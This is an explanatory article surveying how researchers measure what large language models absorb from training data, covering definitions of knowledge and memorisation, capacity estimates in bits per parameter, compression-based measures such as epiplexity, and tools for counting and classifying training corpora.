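# Mapping what large language models absorb from their training data

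## What it would mean to describe everything a model has absorbed

A large language model is a computer program that calculates which words are likely to come next in a text. Companies have built chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude on that ability. The program gets the ability from its training corpus, the trillions of words of web pages, books, news and computer code that its developers feed to it. The finished model retains part of what those texts contain. People can draw on this material by asking the model questions, but nobody can read it directly, and researchers do not agree on what a complete account of it would consist of.

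### From text to numbers

Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence, and researchers compare possible answers to a question this way.

The probabilities depend on the model's weights (also called parameters), the billions or even trillions of numbers that describe the connections inside it. Everything the model retains from its corpus is in these weights. Nobody knows how to choose good weights in advance, so developers start from random ones. As Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes, the model then predicts the next word of a snippet of text, a separate algorithm nudges the weights to make the correct word slightly more likely,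 and the cycle repeats trillions of times.

A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, while its activations are new numbers it computes for each text it processes. Researchers with full access to a model can record both completely and still be unable to predict how it will respond to a new prompt.

Training runs in two stages. Next-token prediction on the corpus produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given, such as a news article, a forum argument or a chess game. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that developers present the model with dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust the weights so that the assistant's replies come closer to what the developers want. Most users have only used models that have been through both stages.

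### In the corpus, in the weights, on request, unasked

People who say that a model "knows" something may mean that the corpus contained it, that the weights retain it, that somebody can elicit it (get the model to state it), or that the model tends to say it without prompting. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a corpus could contain the fact that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair without the weights retaining it, and a model that does retain it might state it only when prompted.

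The developers of the model OLMo have published its training text, so anyone can check what the corpus contained. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches that text for word-for-word matches with the model's output. When OLMo wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," the tool displayed training documents that contain the same words.

A model does not necessarily retain everything in its training data. Training on a sentence once changes the weights only slightly, and training on later text can undo the change. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact, cut off just before the key name or date, and tested whether the models could supply it. GPT-5 and Gemini-3, among the strongest models of the time, did so for 95–98% of 2,150 facts. They missed the rest even though Wikipedia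 is very probably in their training data.

A model that has retained a fact may still fail to recall it when asked. When Calderon and colleagues asked the same models plain questions and did not let them reason step by step first, the models failed on 25–33% of the facts. Part of the problem was the direction of the question. A model may correctly state where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Similarly, a model could answer "1962" when asked about the Space Needle but fail to name the tower Seattle built for the fair.

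A model that gives the date whenever a user asks for it may still write many pages about Seattle without mentioning it. How often a model says something depends on the prompt and on post-training, and measuring that frequency requires many samples.

A correct answer also does not prove that the weights hold that fact, because the model may have worked it out from others. Calderon and colleagues found that models could not supply some facts in the original passage but got them right after step-by-step reasoning. They attributed this to inference or educated guessing, but acknowledged that their test of retention may have missed a few retained facts. And a fact in the weights does not show which document the model learned it from, because many texts contain the same facts. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, had several early models fill in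 words missing from Wikipedia sentences. One of them, a version of ELMo, had not been trained on Wikipedia but did nearly as well as BERT, which had.

### What makes one description better than another

A printout of a model's weights would be complete, but a reader could learn nothing from it. The training corpus is readable where developers publish it, but it doesn't show which parts the model absorbed. A useful description lies somewhere between the two, and five properties help to judge it.

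Coverage is the share of the retained content that the description includes. Nobody knows the total, so any estimate of coverage is rough. Descriptions also vary in their level of detail. For example, "the model has information about Seattle landmarks", "it gives 1962 for the Space Needle" and "it reproduces this sentence word for word" can all be true of the same model. A description at the coarsest level could cover a great deal and still be useless to somebody checking a date.

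A description is faithful if its entries match the model, even where the model is wrong. If a model wrongly places the Seattle World's Fair in 1964, a faithful description records 1964. A link to sources connects an entry to the training documents behind it. A word-for-word match between an entry and a document is evidence of that connection but does not prove it.

Organisation concerns how the entries relate to one another, and direction can matter. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, yet recognised the right answer equally well in multiple-choice form. A description that simply linked "Space Needle" to "1962 World's Fair" would miss that recall can be easier in one direction than the other.

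### Memorisation, knowledge and belief

Memorisation means retaining a particular training text or fact, as opposed to a general regularity. The two can be hard to tell apart from a model's output. A model needs a procedure for multiplication to solve "What is 347 × 28?", an example from Marks and colleagues, because no corpus lists every product. But when OLMo calculated the number of ways to choose 4 things out of 10, *OLMoTrace* found the whole step, including the answer 210, verbatim in the post-training data. The match doesn't show whether OLMo copied the step or computed it.

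Researchers commonly define knowledge with a fill-in-the-blank test. In *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024) remove the last word from a statement such as "The president of the United States in 2024 is Biden". They count the model as having mastered that piece of knowledge if its output is one of the acceptable completions ("Biden", "Joe Biden" and so on). Petroni and colleagues used essentially the same test in 2019 on facts written as subject, relation and object triples, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence).

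A correct answer may be a lucky guess. BERT correctly gave French as the original language of *Mon oncle Benjamin*, but a person who had never heard of the film could guess that from the title. Petroni and colleagues included a baseline that ignores the subject and always gives the most common answer for the relation. On some 34,000 facts, it scored 22.0%, against 32.3% for the larger version of BERT. Much of BERT's score could therefore come from favoring common answers. The review *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021) collects later evidence that BERT could guess from shallow cues in the wording.

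Wording can also lower a score. Petroni and colleagues noticed that rephrasing a blank raised or lowered scores, and argued that any score was therefore a lower bound on what a model knows. A conventional database likewise returns nothing if the user types "is-working-for" where the database has "works-for". But a score is a lower bound only if the correct answers reflect knowledge rather than guesses. Because guesses can raise the score and awkward phrasing can lower it, a single fill-in-the-blank result is neither a lower nor an upper bound on what a model knows. The 2021 review also reports that BERT's accuracy fell steeply when experimenters inserted irrelevant statements or negations into the prompts, which suggests that some of its right answers rested on loose association.

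Calderon and colleagues respond by splitting the definition in two. They put each question q to a model eight times and compute a grade g(q), the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect answers together. For a fact f, with E as its set of training-like prompts and Q as its set of plain questions:

$$\text{encodes } f:\ \exists\, q \in E,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad\qquad \text{knows } f:\ \forall\, q \in Q,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

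A model encodes a fact if at least one training-like prompt brings it out more often than not. It knows the fact only if each of four plain questions, two wordings in each direction, also brings it out more often than not. These criteria prevent one badly worded prompt from hiding a stored fact and one lucky answer from counting as knowledge. The researchers also discarded facts that looked easy to guess. When the models were allowed to reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they encoded but did not directly know, so whether a model counts as knowing a fact also depends on how much computation the tester allows.

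Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, object to judging a model by the one answer it happens to produce. BERT's response to "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in" shows why. It put Rome first and Florence, the right answer, second, with the same log probability to one decimal place. A test of the top answer scores this as total ignorance. Gekhman and colleagues instead let a function S score every candidate answer, form all pairs of a correct answer a and a plausible wrong answer ã, and count how often the correct one wins:

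$$K_q = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a,\tilde a) \text{ with } S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)}{\text{number of all pairs } (a,\tilde a)}$$

A value of 1 means the model ranks every correct answer above every wrong one. The wrong answers have to be plausible, because an Italian name alone makes Florence a more likely answer than Oslo. The researchers therefore drew them from 1,000 answers the model had generated.

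The result depends on what S is computed from. Gekhman and colleagues tested three fairly small models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. On average, a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, revealed 40% more knowledge than the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Calderon and colleagues suspect that a better prompt could bring out much of this hidden knowledge. The experiment cannot settle whether they are right, because it used only one wording per question to limit costs. Either way, a claim that a model knows some percentage of a set of facts means little without a description of how that knowledge was tested.

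Unlike knowledge, a belief can be false. In the thin sense that applies to models, it is a claim that a model outputs with some consistency. Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Mining the Mind*, write of the "knowledge (or beliefs)" of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. "Beliefs" is the safer word, since only about 75% of the statements they checked were accurate. Whether a model believes anything in a fuller sense is contested. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, hold that these systems have no conception of truth and falsity.

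### Availability bias

All of these definitions start from a fact that somebody already has in mind. A researcher who tests a list of 50,000 facts, about as many as Petroni and colleagues used, cannot discover anything that the list leaves out. Ghosh and colleagues call this availability bias, a term they borrow from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A knowledge crawl instead queries a model about one entity and then about every entity named in its answers. One such crawl of GPT-4.1 produced 100 million statements about 6.1 million entities. These included image file names for logos, album covers and signatures, which a researcher would probably not think to test.

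Asking the model for an overview does not solve the problem. When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT how many individual persons it knew, it replied that it did not "know" any, although the crawl had collected about 1.2 million. ChatGPT also guessed that it knew more about Chinese entities than about Canadian ones, but the crawl found more than three times as many Canadian ones. These replies are text about what a chatbot might plausibly know and are not based on a count. The crawl is an imperfect measure because it includes invented entities and its English prompts produced content that was 91.5% English. It reduces availability bias but does not remove it, because the results still depend on the starting point and the form of the questions.

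### Database, compressed copy, cultural technology, simulator

The choice of method reflects a disagreement about what kind of thing a model is. Petroni and colleagues treated the model as an implicit database. Their best evidence was a comparison between BERT and a conventional program that extracts facts from text. They gave the program the sentences that stated the facts, plus generous help in matching names, and it scored 33.8% on the 34,000 facts. BERT, with no such help and no extra training, scored 32.3%. On a smaller set of birthplaces, birth dates and places of death, BERT scored 10.5% and the program scored 7.6%.

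A complete list of triples could be enough to describe what models have absorbed if they are databases, but they do not seem to keep each entry in a definite place the way a database does. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers can sometimes change a model's knowledge of a concept by editing one part of the model, even when there is strong evidence that the concept sits in another part. Ghosh and colleagues found that inconsistency was a major problem in the statements they analysed. A list of triples also has no natural place for the ability to multiply or for a prose style.

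On a second view, the model is a lossy compression of its corpus. Farrell and colleagues adopt the phrase "lossy JPEGs", after the image format that shrinks photographs by discarding detail. The weights take up much less room than the corpus, so some information must be lost, and training favours whatever helps to predict a lot of text. Measurements of capacity have since quantified this. A full description would then be a map of losses, showing which parts of the corpus survive and how precisely. One such map might be enough, but drawing it requires the corpus, which most companies don't release.

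Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate on what is common in the training data and least accurate on what is rare. Calderon and colleagues found that the share of facts the strongest models encoded was only a few percentage points lower for obscure facts than for popular ones, but the share they could recall was often more than 25 points lower. At least for facts in Wikipedia, much of the blur comes from failures to recall what the model has encoded, and a JPEG has no equivalent of such failures.

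Farrell and colleagues regard large models not only as a form of compression but also as a cultural and social technology, a means by which people use information that other people have gathered. Other examples are market prices, which sum up what many buyers and sellers know, and library catalogues, which make collections usable. In their example, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's replies. Models can also rework the material, turning a plain argument into flowery metaphor or the reverse. A later essay, *AI as Social Technology*, restates the comparison, grouping libraries with languages and markets with bureaucracies.

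An inventory of facts would describe a model poorly, because it would omit the people behind the content and the operations that users can perform on it. A final description also seems impossible, since new users keep finding new operations. Still, libraries have catalogues, so comparing a model to a library gives no reason to stop cataloguing what the model has absorbed. The comparison mainly makes it more important to link that content to its sources.

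The simulator view is a stronger objection to the idea of a single description. Marks and colleagues present a recent version of it and credit writers who had been discussing it since 2022. A corpus contains the work of millions of authors who disagree, joke, lie and make mistakes, and training rewards a model for predicting what each of them wrote. In one of their examples, a base model continues a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To write the next lines well, the model has to keep Linda's beliefs separate from David's, and neither set is the model's own. By the same logic, if a tour guide in a novel gives the wrong date for the Space Needle, the model should keep using that date in the guide's dialogue.

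If this is right, every entry in a description needs to identify the speaker. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. The weights presumably still held the number 50. Post-training narrows the range of speakers by favouring one character, the Assistant. A researcher could try to write down what the Assistant asserts, but this would leave out what only other characters would say.

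Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. Some of their evidence also makes the task look less hopeless. Models use the same internal representations for the Assistant as for other characters, and those representations largely survive post-training. If the characters share content in this way, a description might consist of one shared set of content and a record of which speakers assert which parts of it.

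## How much information the weights can hold

A model's weights are a finite set of numbers, so they can retain only a limited amount of information. Researchers call this limit the model's capacity and usually state it in bits per parameter. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Developers commonly store each parameter as a 16-bit number, but models use only a fraction of those bits to retain information from their training data.

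### Memorisation as a shorter code

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, start from an old link between prediction and compression. Arithmetic coding uses a model's probabilities to compress a text x to about −log₂ p(x) bits, where p(x) is the probability the model gives x. A token with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. If training on a text has made its compressed form shorter, the weights have retained something that helps to predict it.

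This may be something general, such as a procedure for arithmetic. Morris and colleagues therefore compare the trained model with a reference model that stands for general knowledge of this kind of data. They define the unintended memorisation of a text x, written U(x) here, as

$$U(x) = L(x \mid \text{reference}) - L(x \mid \text{reference and trained})$$

L is the length of the shortest possible description of x, given the models after the bar. No program can compute that length in general, so the researchers estimate it from code lengths. For the last term they use whichever of the two models gives x the higher probability:

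$$U(x) \approx \log_2 \max\{p_{\text{trained}}(x),\, p_{\text{reference}}(x)\} - \log_2 p_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

Suppose the reference model needs 30 bits to encode a sentence about the Space Needle and the trained model needs 22. The unintended memorisation is the difference, 8 bits. It would be zero if the trained model needed 30 bits or more. Any other information the trained model has about the sentence counts as generalisation.

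The split between unintended memorisation and generalisation depends on which reference model is used. If the reference model has also learned the date 1962 from other texts, the date counts as generalisation, although both models have memorised it in the ordinary sense. "Generalisation" here therefore includes widely repeated facts as well as grammar and arithmetic.

### Filling small models with random strings

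Random strings avoid this ambiguity because they contain no general pattern to learn. Morris and colleagues built strings of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704 bits. They then trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on datasets of different sizes. The models had 100,000 to 20 million parameters, and each was trained for a million steps.

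Models with enough capacity memorised the small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For example, a model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits, the content of roughly 36,000 strings. Switching the parameters from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not hold memorised data. These figures are lower bounds, because another training method might produce weights that store more.

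Once a dataset of random strings exceeds capacity, the model retains less of each string and the total stays the same. The researchers also trained models on deduplicated 64-token passages from FineWeb, a large collection of web text. With these passages, however, unintended memorisation, measured against a larger reference model, rose as the dataset grew and then fell. The models' loss on unseen passages, the average code length per token, got worse as the dataset approached capacity, then improved rapidly beyond that point, a pattern known as double descent. One explanation is that a model without room for each passage has to store what the passages have in common.

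The researchers also gave the models the first 32 tokens of training passages and checked whether they reproduced the rest word for word. Models trained on very small datasets reproduced every passage. Models trained on large datasets still reproduced some, but at nearly the same rate as passages they had never seen. A word-for-word match is therefore weak evidence of memorisation when the passage is easy to predict.

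Memorisation was also uneven. In a 20-million-parameter model trained past its capacity on mostly English text, 17 of the 20 most memorised passages contained Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from a single token.

Morris and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters only for a separate test of whether the loss on a passage reveals if it was in the training data. Using results from the small models, they fitted a formula that predicts the test's success from the ratio of capacity to dataset size. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the larger models came within 0.03 of predicted scores of 0.55 and 0.95. Where the formula predicted 0.75, they scored 0.71 and 0.66. For models trained on more than 100 tokens per parameter, as current ones are, the formula predicts a score at chance. The test would then be unable to detect the average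 training passage, though it might still detect unusual ones.

### Why other experiments give other figures

Using invented facts, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Part of the gap between this and the 3.6 bits estimated from random strings may come from what each experiment counts. Every token of a random string counts as stored content, but in a sentence about an invented person only the facts count, although the model also has to learn the wording.

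*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports a much lower figure of 0.785 bits per parameter. Its models had to memorise a random label for each set of four random tokens. The score counted only the label, worth just under 7 bits, although a model must also retain something about the input tokens to tell examples apart. The models had only about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. Training included strong weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, and dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network. Song and Ye do not explain the gap between 0.785 and 3.6, but each of these differences could plausibly lower the figure.

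The length of training matters too. Tan, Du and Feng (2026, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*) repeated the random-string experiment on a model with 2.2 million parameters. They also tested LoRA adapters, small sets of new weights that developers train on top of a frozen model. They placed some on the model's attention layers, which move information between tokens, and others on its MLP layers, which process each token separately.

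| What Tan and colleagues trained | Trainable parameters | Bits per parameter after 16,000 steps | After 64,000 | After 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| Large adapter on all layers | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| Small adapter on MLP layers | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| Small adapter on attention layers | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |

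The full model's result, which was still rising slowly when training ended, is close to the 3.83 bits that Morris and colleagues found at the same 32-bit precision. The two small adapters had almost the same number of parameters, yet the one on the MLP layers stored 51% more per parameter.

Tan and colleagues saw an even larger difference when they added one trainable number that scaled the network's output. This raised the amount stored by an adapter on a frozen network with random weights from 0.71 to 3.23 bits per parameter. Without the scaling, the network's output was too weak to give any token a high probability.

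A figure in bits per parameter therefore describes one design, trained in one way on one kind of data. The full models in these random-string experiments are also thousands of times smaller than the largest language models, and nobody has shown that the same figure holds for models that large.

### The limit set against a corpus

Even a rough figure shows how little of a corpus can survive in detail. Consider a model with 32 billion parameters trained on 4.6 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store

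$$32\times10^{9} \times 3.6 \approx 115\times10^{9}\ \text{bits} \approx 14.4\ \text{gigabytes}$$

That is one bit for every 40 training tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could store 8 gigabytes, and at 0.785 bits, about 3 gigabytes. Many models have even less room relative to their data. Morris and colleagues cite a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which works out to one bit for every 520 tokens.

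The better a model can predict the corpus, the less of it the weights would need to store. An 8.1-million-parameter model that Tan and colleagues trained on Wikipedia articles had a loss of about 4.1 bits per token on unseen text. At that rate, the 4.6 trillion tokens would take up 19 trillion bits, 165 times what the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model could hold. A model of that size would predict text much better, but even at one bit per token, storing the corpus exactly would take 40 times the capacity of its weights.

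The calculation does not mean, however, that the model retains one-fortieth of its corpus, because text is not random data. A stored bit of a random string helps to predict only that string, while a rule of grammar helps in millions of sentences. The small Wikipedia model has a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, so guessing at random would require 11 bits per token. Training reduced this by almost 7 bits per token, or some 820 million bits over the 120 million tokens of its training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its weights could hold only 29 million bits, so most of the reduction must come from regularities that the model uses repeatedly.

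### Training as lossy compression

A model's capacity determines how much information it must discard, but not which information. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning is Forgetting* that training is a form of lossy compression that keeps information useful for predicting text and discards the rest.

They base this on the information bottleneck, a theory of what a good internal representation should keep. Let X be the input tokens, Y the tokens that follow, and Z the model's activations. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much the activations reveal about the input, and I(Y;Z) measures how much they reveal about what comes next. The ideal activations minimise

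$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z)$$

where β sets how much predictive information is worth. In practice, Conklin and colleagues divide I(Y;Z) by I(X;Z). The closer the ratio is to 1, the less the activations carry that does not help prediction.

They followed the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 through its training, using 10,000 samples of web text. At first the activations carried more and more information about the following tokens. Later, around the time the loss levelled off, they began to carry less about the input, and the ratio moved towards 1. The 32-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. The 1-billion-parameter version went through the first phase, then drifted slowly away from the ideal, which suggests that this kind of compression requires a certain model size. Across 47 models with public weights, the ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks.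 The amount of information about the following tokens, taken alone, had almost no correlation with performance.

The "forgetting" in the title refers to information about the text the model is currently processing, because Conklin and colleagues measured activations. A model could discard the exact wording of a question about Seattle from its activations and still have the date 1962 in its weights. The measurements cover at most four tokens of context, because longer sequences are too rare to give reliable estimates. Earlier studies of simpler networks found that the compression phase can depend on the network's design and that a network can generalise without it. The results support the idea that training favours predictive information, but they don't show which facts a model has lost.

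### Facts too rare to keep

A more direct argument about facts starts from how often they appear in the training data. It is part of a wider effort to explain models through compression. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) extends this effort to knowledge acquisition and to scaling laws, which describe how models improve regularly as their size and training data grow.

Rank all facts from the most to the least common in the corpus. Suppose their frequencies follow a power law, so that the fact at rank r makes up a share f(r) = c·r⁻ᵃ of all factual statements, with a greater than 1. Suppose also that each fact takes b bits to store and saves the same number of bits whenever it comes up. A model with a capacity of C bits has room for K = C/b facts. It gets the lowest loss by storing the K most common ones, so everything below rank K is lost. The share of statements whose facts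 are missing is then approximately

$$\sum_{r>K} c\,r^{-a} \approx \frac{c}{a-1}\,K^{1-a}$$

If a is 2, doubling the capacity halves the missing share. If a is 1.5, so that rare facts make up more of the corpus, doubling the capacity reduces the missing share by only 29%. Each further improvement requires storing rarer facts. This link between capacity and rare facts also suggests a way to estimate a model's undisclosed size from the rare facts it can recall.

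Real models are unlikely to have such a sharp cutoff. Tan and colleagues inserted random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits, into the data for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) and trained on that data for three passes. The adapter stored an average of 4.5 bits of a number if it appeared once in the data, 18.9 bits if it appeared four times and 23.8 bits if it appeared sixteen times. Rare facts may therefore leave partial traces that make the right answer more likely without making it the model's first choice.

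How much an adapter stores also depends on the training method. When Tan and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers it generates itself, the adapter stored none of the numbers. The model never generated one, so it was never rewarded for one.

Whether a text is worth storing also depends on how predictable it is. The Japanese and Chinese passages in the experiment by Morris and colleagues were rare, but they were so hard to predict that memorising them saved many bits at once. A fact that the model can infer from others may need no storage of its own. Calderon and colleagues found that the strongest models encoded obscure Wikipedia facts almost as often as popular ones, so any frequency cutoff in those models must lie mostly among facts rarer than the ones the researchers tested.

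### Structure that a limited learner can find

Random strings can fill a model's weights without helping it on new data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", a measure that excludes such content and counts only the structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract.

The definition considers every program P that assigns probabilities to data and runs within a time limit T. Describing a dataset X with such a program takes |P| bits for the program itself, plus the bits needed to encode the data with its probabilities. Let P* be the program that makes the expected total smallest:

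$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\left\{|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\},\qquad S_T(X)=|P^*|,\qquad H_T(X)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P^*(X)}\right]$$

The length of that program, S_T, is the epiplexity. The remainder, H_T, is the part of the data that looks random to the learner. The best program for random strings is a very short one that treats all strings as equally likely, so their epiplexity is close to zero. Finzi and colleagues expect epiplexity to be orders of magnitude smaller than the random part in typical datasets.

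Epiplexity depends on the learner because it assumes a limit on computing time. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to a fixed rule. Under rule 15, the models quickly learned a simple pattern. Under rule 30, the result looked random and they learned nothing. Under rule 54, they kept improving slowly, and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, and a learner with unlimited computing power could apply them directly, but a limited learner has to find patterns in what they produce.

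The order of the data can also change how much there is to learn. Chess records that gave the final board before the moves had higher epiplexity than records that gave the moves first, at least with enough computing power. Working out the moves from the final board requires a richer understanding of the game than working out the board from the moves, which is straightforward.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. The simpler method adds up how far the loss on each new piece of data Z_i, measured before the model trains on it, lies above the loss of the final model:

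$$|P_{\text{preq}}| \approx \sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\left(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)} - \log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\right)$$

Here P_i is the model after i training steps and P_M is the final model. On a graph, the sum is the area between the loss curve and its final level. If the loss never falls, the model has extracted nothing, and if it falls at once and then stays flat, there was little to extract. A long, substantial decline means the model has taken in a lot of structure.

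Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate isn't rigorous. It is the difference between two upper bounds, so it may not be one itself, and it doesn't guarantee a program that runs within the time limit. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives such estimates some support. It proves that a related quantity, prequential regret, can serve as an upper bound on the description length of a network's parameters, measured relative to the range of parameters that the training method tends to produce.

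*Requential Coding* (2026) develops a stricter method that builds an actual code for the trained model. A student model trains on text generated by a series of teacher models, and the code contains only the information needed to reproduce that text from the student's predictions. The code gets longer as the teacher's predictions move further from the student's. Finzi and colleagues found that the loss-curve estimate was typically several times larger than the stricter one, but that both ranked datasets in a similar order. The loss curve is therefore better suited to comparing datasets than to measuring how many bits of structure a model contains.

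Capacity and epiplexity both measure an amount of information without identifying what that information is. Two copies of the same model, each trained to capacity on a different set of random strings, would store about the same number of bits but have no strings in common. The 14.4-gigabyte figure for the 32-billion-parameter model does not show whether the weights contain the date of the Space Needle, whether that date is correct, or which texts it came from.

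## Surveys of the training text itself

A model can retain only what its training supplied, so a natural first step is to describe the training corpus. A person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 30,000 years to read six trillion tokens, so researchers use software to count what a corpus contains, search it for given phrases or sort its documents into categories. All three methods require access to the text. When developers keep it secret, researchers have to infer its contents from the finished model or its tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens.

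### Counting and searching

*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) was an early survey that compared many corpora in the same way. It applied sixteen analyses to ten corpora totaling more than 35 terabytes. The analyses rely on counting and searching. Counting goes through the whole corpus and tallies features such as document lengths or web addresses. Searching uses an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word, much as a book's index lists pages.

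A big corpus contains too many different ten-token sequences to tally in a computer's memory, so the program converts each sequence into a short code, called a hash, and counts the hashes. Two different sequences occasionally get the same hash, which makes the counts slightly inexact. Hashes can also be used to find duplicate documents, since identical documents have identical hashes.

About half the documents in RedPajama, a corpus built to reproduce the training data of Meta's LLaMA model, were duplicates, as were about half of those in LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions. In The Pile, another corpus, over 60% were duplicates because its makers deliberately included some sources more than once. The most common ten-token sequence in The Pile was a row of ten dashes. A corpus can therefore contain much less distinct content than its size suggests, and its most frequent sequences may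 be formatting.

A search finds only what someone thought to look for, so it has the same availability bias as a list of test questions. Counting sequences avoids this bias, and Elazar and colleagues came across the dashes that way. But a list of frequent sequences gives little information about the documents' topics.

### How a suffix array counts any phrase

One way to look up phrases quickly is to count them all in advance and store the counts in a table. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of five-token phrases alone would need 28 terabytes, and longer phrases far more. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the text.

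Take the sentence "the fair closed but the fair left the needle", and treat each word as a token. A suffix is everything from a given word to the end. The sentence has nine suffixes, which sort alphabetically as follows:

| Rank | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | but the fair left the needle |
| 2 | 3 | closed but the fair left the needle |
| 3 | 2 | fair closed but the fair left the needle |
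| 4 | 6 | fair left the needle |
| 5 | 7 | left the needle |
| 6 | 9 | needle |
| 7 | 1 | the fair closed but the fair left the needle |
| 8 | 5 | the fair left the needle |
| 9 | 8 | the needle |

The suffix array is the middle column: 4, 3, 2, 6, 7, 9, 1, 5, 8. The computer doesn't need to store the suffixes themselves, because it can look them up in the original text.

Every occurrence of a phrase begins a suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. "The fair" begins the suffixes at ranks 7 and 8, so it occurs twice. "The" begins those at ranks 7 to 9, so it occurs three times. To count a phrase, the program only has to find the first and last of these ranks. For each one, it checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain that rank, and repeats with the remaining half. Even a trillion suffixes require only about 40 checks per rank.

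The index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its position in the list. Liu and colleagues built indexes for four corpora with a total of 5 trillion tokens. On RedPajama, counting a phrase took less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase was. OLMoTrace uses this kind of index to match a model's output with its training text.

The researchers also used the index to measure how much new text repeats old text. At each position in a set of documents held out from The Pile, they took the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurred in the rest of the corpus. In 47% of cases, the actual next token was the one that followed that run in more than half of its occurrences. The method was good at completing common phrases and names but poor at recalling facts. Exact matching is similarly weak for counting facts. A search for "built for the 1962 World's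 Fair" misses a page that says Seattle put up its tower for the fair of 1962, and it counts a page that says the claim is false.

### Sorting pages by topic and format

In *Organize the Web* (2025), Wettig, Lo and colleagues present WebOrganizer, which classifies every web page into one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. An article reporting an experiment, for instance, would be "Science & Technology" and "Academic Writing". The researchers started from existing web directories and revised the categories after seeing how a language model applied them to sample pages.

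Labelling a whole corpus with a large model would cost too much, so the researchers trained small classifiers, with 140 million parameters, to imitate one, a technique called distillation. The classifiers learned first from a million labels produced by the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, then from 80,000 labels produced by the 405-billion-parameter version. The researchers used them to annotate a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

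Two sets of labels are worth having only if one doesn't simply repeat the other. Wettig and colleagues measured the overlap between topic T and format F with normalised mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NMI}(T;F)=\frac{2\,I(T;F)}{H(T)+H(F)}$$

H is the entropy of a set of labels, the average information in one label, and I is the information that the two sets share. A value of 0 means that knowing a page's topic doesn't help predict its format, and 1 means that each determines the other. The result was about 0.10, so topic and format were only weakly related, with a few understandable exceptions such as software development and documentation.

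The researchers also tried clustering, which groups similar pages without any categories chosen in advance. Their 24 clusters had a normalized mutual information (NMI) of about 0.46 with the topic labels but only 0.13 with the format labels, and using 576 clusters hardly changed this. Automatic clusters can therefore show roughly what a corpus is about while missing whether it consists of tutorials, forum posts or advertisements. Missing the format could matter for mapping a model, because a model learns styles and procedures as well as facts.

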